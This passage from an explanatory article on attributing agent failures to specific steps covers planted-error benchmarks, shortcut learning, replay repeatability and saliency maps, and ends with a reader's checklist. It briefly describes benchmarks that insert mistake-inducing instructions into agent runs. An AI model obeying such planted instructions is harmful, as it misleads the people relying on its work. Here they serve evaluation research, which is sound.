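The experts may not have applied the definition this literally, because Zhang and colleagues also describe them as choosing the most serious mistakes. Either way, a high score on the benchmark shows that a method can reproduce the experts' choices. To find out whether a chosen step changed the outcome, someone has to change that step and see what happens.

*REFLECT* combines the two approaches. A model identifies a suspect step, replays the episode with a correction for the suspected error, and uses the result to revise its answer. On four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model. But as with CausalFlow's repairs, a correction that makes the episode succeed doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure.

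### Planted causes can leave traces

Another way to test a method is to create failures whose cause is known. Shah's three-step examples and the SkillLuck task are tests of this kind, but they are much simpler than real logs. Some newer benchmarks therefore plant errors in realistic runs. Who&When Pro, for example, inserts an instruction that induces a mistake at one step and then lets the agent continue.

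Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planting an error can make it too easy to find. They trained a simple classifier on the words in each step and gave it one step at a time, so it couldn't check whether a claim contradicted something earlier in the log. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, one of the agents in Who&When Pro, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found it in 58.8%. For another agent, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs.

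ALFAgent's logs contain an even simpler clue. The software recorded the agent's reasoning up to the planted error but not afterwards, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on the labels, and both reached at least 99.7% accuracy. When Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the training run. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which is a form of the causal confusion described earlier.

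Methods that find planted errors can also do badly on natural ones. The test set of AFTraj, another benchmark, has 108 planted errors and 55 failures that the agents produced themselves.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie overall only because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural failures. All the coding failures are planted, and most of the natural failures come from other tasks, so part of the contrast between the two kinds may be due to the tasks.

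Xu and Gao suggest looking separately at the cases where a simple rule fails. GPT-4.1 was right about 46 of the 81 AFTraj failures that the classifier got wrong, which is good evidence that GPT-4.1 did more than recognise suspicious wording.

### Repeating the measurement

Replays are stronger evidence than labels, but an analyst who runs the same replay test twice will get two different estimates. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) measured how much the estimates can differ, using an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter language model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The audit replayed 27,520 continuations from 172 turns in recorded episodes. It ran them in two banks, A and B, with independent random seeds, and each bank ran every action under comparison 16 times.

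The two banks gave fairly similar estimates of the size of the effects. The estimates differed by 5.6 percentage points on average, and their Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.736. The rankings of the effects by size were much less similar, with a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order, of 0.330.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose two banks estimate the effects of six steps, in percentage points:

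| Step | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 because both banks show one large effect and five tiny ones. The Spearman correlation is −0.14 because the tiny effects are in opposite orders in the two banks. Either bank is good enough for finding step 1, but not for ranking all six steps.

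Because of the low Spearman correlation, a researcher who used one bank as the truth would also underestimate every other method. If the errors in the two banks are independent, even a perfect ranking would have a correlation of only about √0.33 ≈ 0.57 with that bank's ranking.

Agreement was better when the audit compared turns within the same episode, but this could be calculated for only some episodes. Chen and colleagues' rankings of messages were also more repeatable, but those rankings compared alternatives in the same situation.

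The audit also compared the replays with ways of scoring steps that need less computation. A language-model judge's scores had a weak positive alignment with the replayed effects (0.114, where 0 means no alignment), but it was unclear whether they added anything beyond a control score. The data were also insufficient to tell whether hindsight scores, which depend on how likely an action looks once the outcome is known, aligned with the replayed effects at all.

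The first version of the audit claimed that no signal did better than chance. The latest version reports the judge's alignment as a modest positive finding and calls the other comparisons unresolved, meaning that the data are compatible with both no benefit and a useful one. As Haiyue Zhang points out, an unresolved difference does not show that two methods are equally good.

### Comparing the chosen step with a random one

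The audit's strongest test was whether scores could help rescue 30 failed episodes. The scores, based on either the agent's confidence in its actions or a comparison of its probabilities with a reference model's, determined where to try a different action. At each of those positions, the audit picked the alternative with the most successes in bank A, then used bank B to measure how well it worked, so that luck in bank A couldn't inflate the result.

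| Comparison | Difference in success rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| New action or original action, at the same positions | +8.54 points | Changing the action helped |
| Positions chosen by scores or at random, with the same rule for choosing actions | +3.33 points | Unresolved |

The gain of 8.54 points is evidence that the new actions were better than the original ones at those positions. On its own, it isn't evidence that the scores found the steps that mattered, because trying several alternatives and keeping the best can help at many steps in a failed episode, including steps that didn't cause the failure. The comparison with random positions leaves 3.33 points that could be due to the choice of position, and 30 episodes are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

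Adding information from the replay counts also seemed to improve the results, by 7.5 points in the original banks. When the audit measured this again with two fresh banks, C and D, and a free choice among all positions, the improvement was 0.83 points and unresolved. Both the banks and the available positions changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone. The audit reused the same 30 failed episodes, so it didn't test the improvement on new tasks.

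A final experiment trained a smaller model with and without hindsight information. The version with hindsight was ahead by two of 128 test tasks (1.56 points) after three updates and behind by two after six. Only 7 of the 96 groups of training episodes for the hindsight version contained both better and worse outcomes, so it had little opportunity to learn from comparing them. The experiment doesn't establish whether hindsight scores are useful for training.

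These results come from one environment and mostly one agent, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the design does. The same kind of comparison weakened the case for EDGE's scores in Pong and strengthened the case for RICE's choice of states.

### From correlation to intervention

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) gave an early warning about explanations that nobody had tested by intervention. It studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's decisions. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a saliency map may highlight the area around a tunnel through the wall, and a viewer can easily conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

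If the agent were responding to the tunnel, the saliency map's highlighting should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. Atrey and colleagues tested this in an editable version of the game by mirroring the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side. The pattern around the tunnel did not carry over in the same way, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The original map correctly showed what affected the network's output in that frame, but the explanation about tunnels was the viewer's own, and the test contradicted it. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

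Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, first through correlation and then through intervention. They examined which features of ten language models' written reasoning on maths and science problems predicted a correct answer. These features included length and review, which is the share of the text in which the model went back over earlier steps. They also drew each piece of reasoning as a graph and calculated the failed-step fraction, the share of steps in lines of thought that the model later abandoned.

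Longer reasoning and more review were both correlated with lower accuracy. Hard problems could produce this pattern, as they do in the logs of coding agents, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same problem. The fraction of failed steps predicted correctness more consistently than reasoning length or the amount of review. But an attempt might contain many failed steps because it had already gone wrong for another reason.

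They then ran two experiments. In the first, they generated several attempts at each problem and used each feature in turn to select one. Choosing the attempt with the smallest fraction of failed steps raised accuracy most. This is useful in practice, but it only shows that the feature predicts correct answers, because selecting an attempt doesn't change anything in it. In the second, they removed abandoned branches from the reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy rose significantly, which is evidence that failed branches mislead the model even after it has abandoned them.

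The edit shows the effect of deleting failed branches from text that the model then reads, which is a narrower claim than "failed steps cause wrong answers". Preventing the model from exploring those branches might have a different effect, since a failed attempt can also help the model avoid the same mistake later. Deleting text also shortens the reasoning and gives the model a history it didn't write. Macar and colleagues found, using handwritten sentences, that such a history can itself change what the model does next.

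### A checklist for readers

Someone who receives an explanation of the form "step 12 caused the failure" can ask:

1. What would the agent have done instead at step 12, and does the comparison let it continue as usual afterwards?
2. Does the claim concern this particular episode or an average over many similar ones?
3. Did anyone change the step and run the episode on, or does the claim rest on reading the log or on a predictive score?
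4. If there were replays, did they include the original action, and how many runs did each action get?
5. Did the analyst measure the effect on fresh runs, or on the same runs that made the step stand out?
6. Would a second, independent analysis name the same step?
7. How well would a random step do, or a simple rule such as always naming the last one?
8. Had something already gone wrong before step 12 that could explain both the step and the failure?
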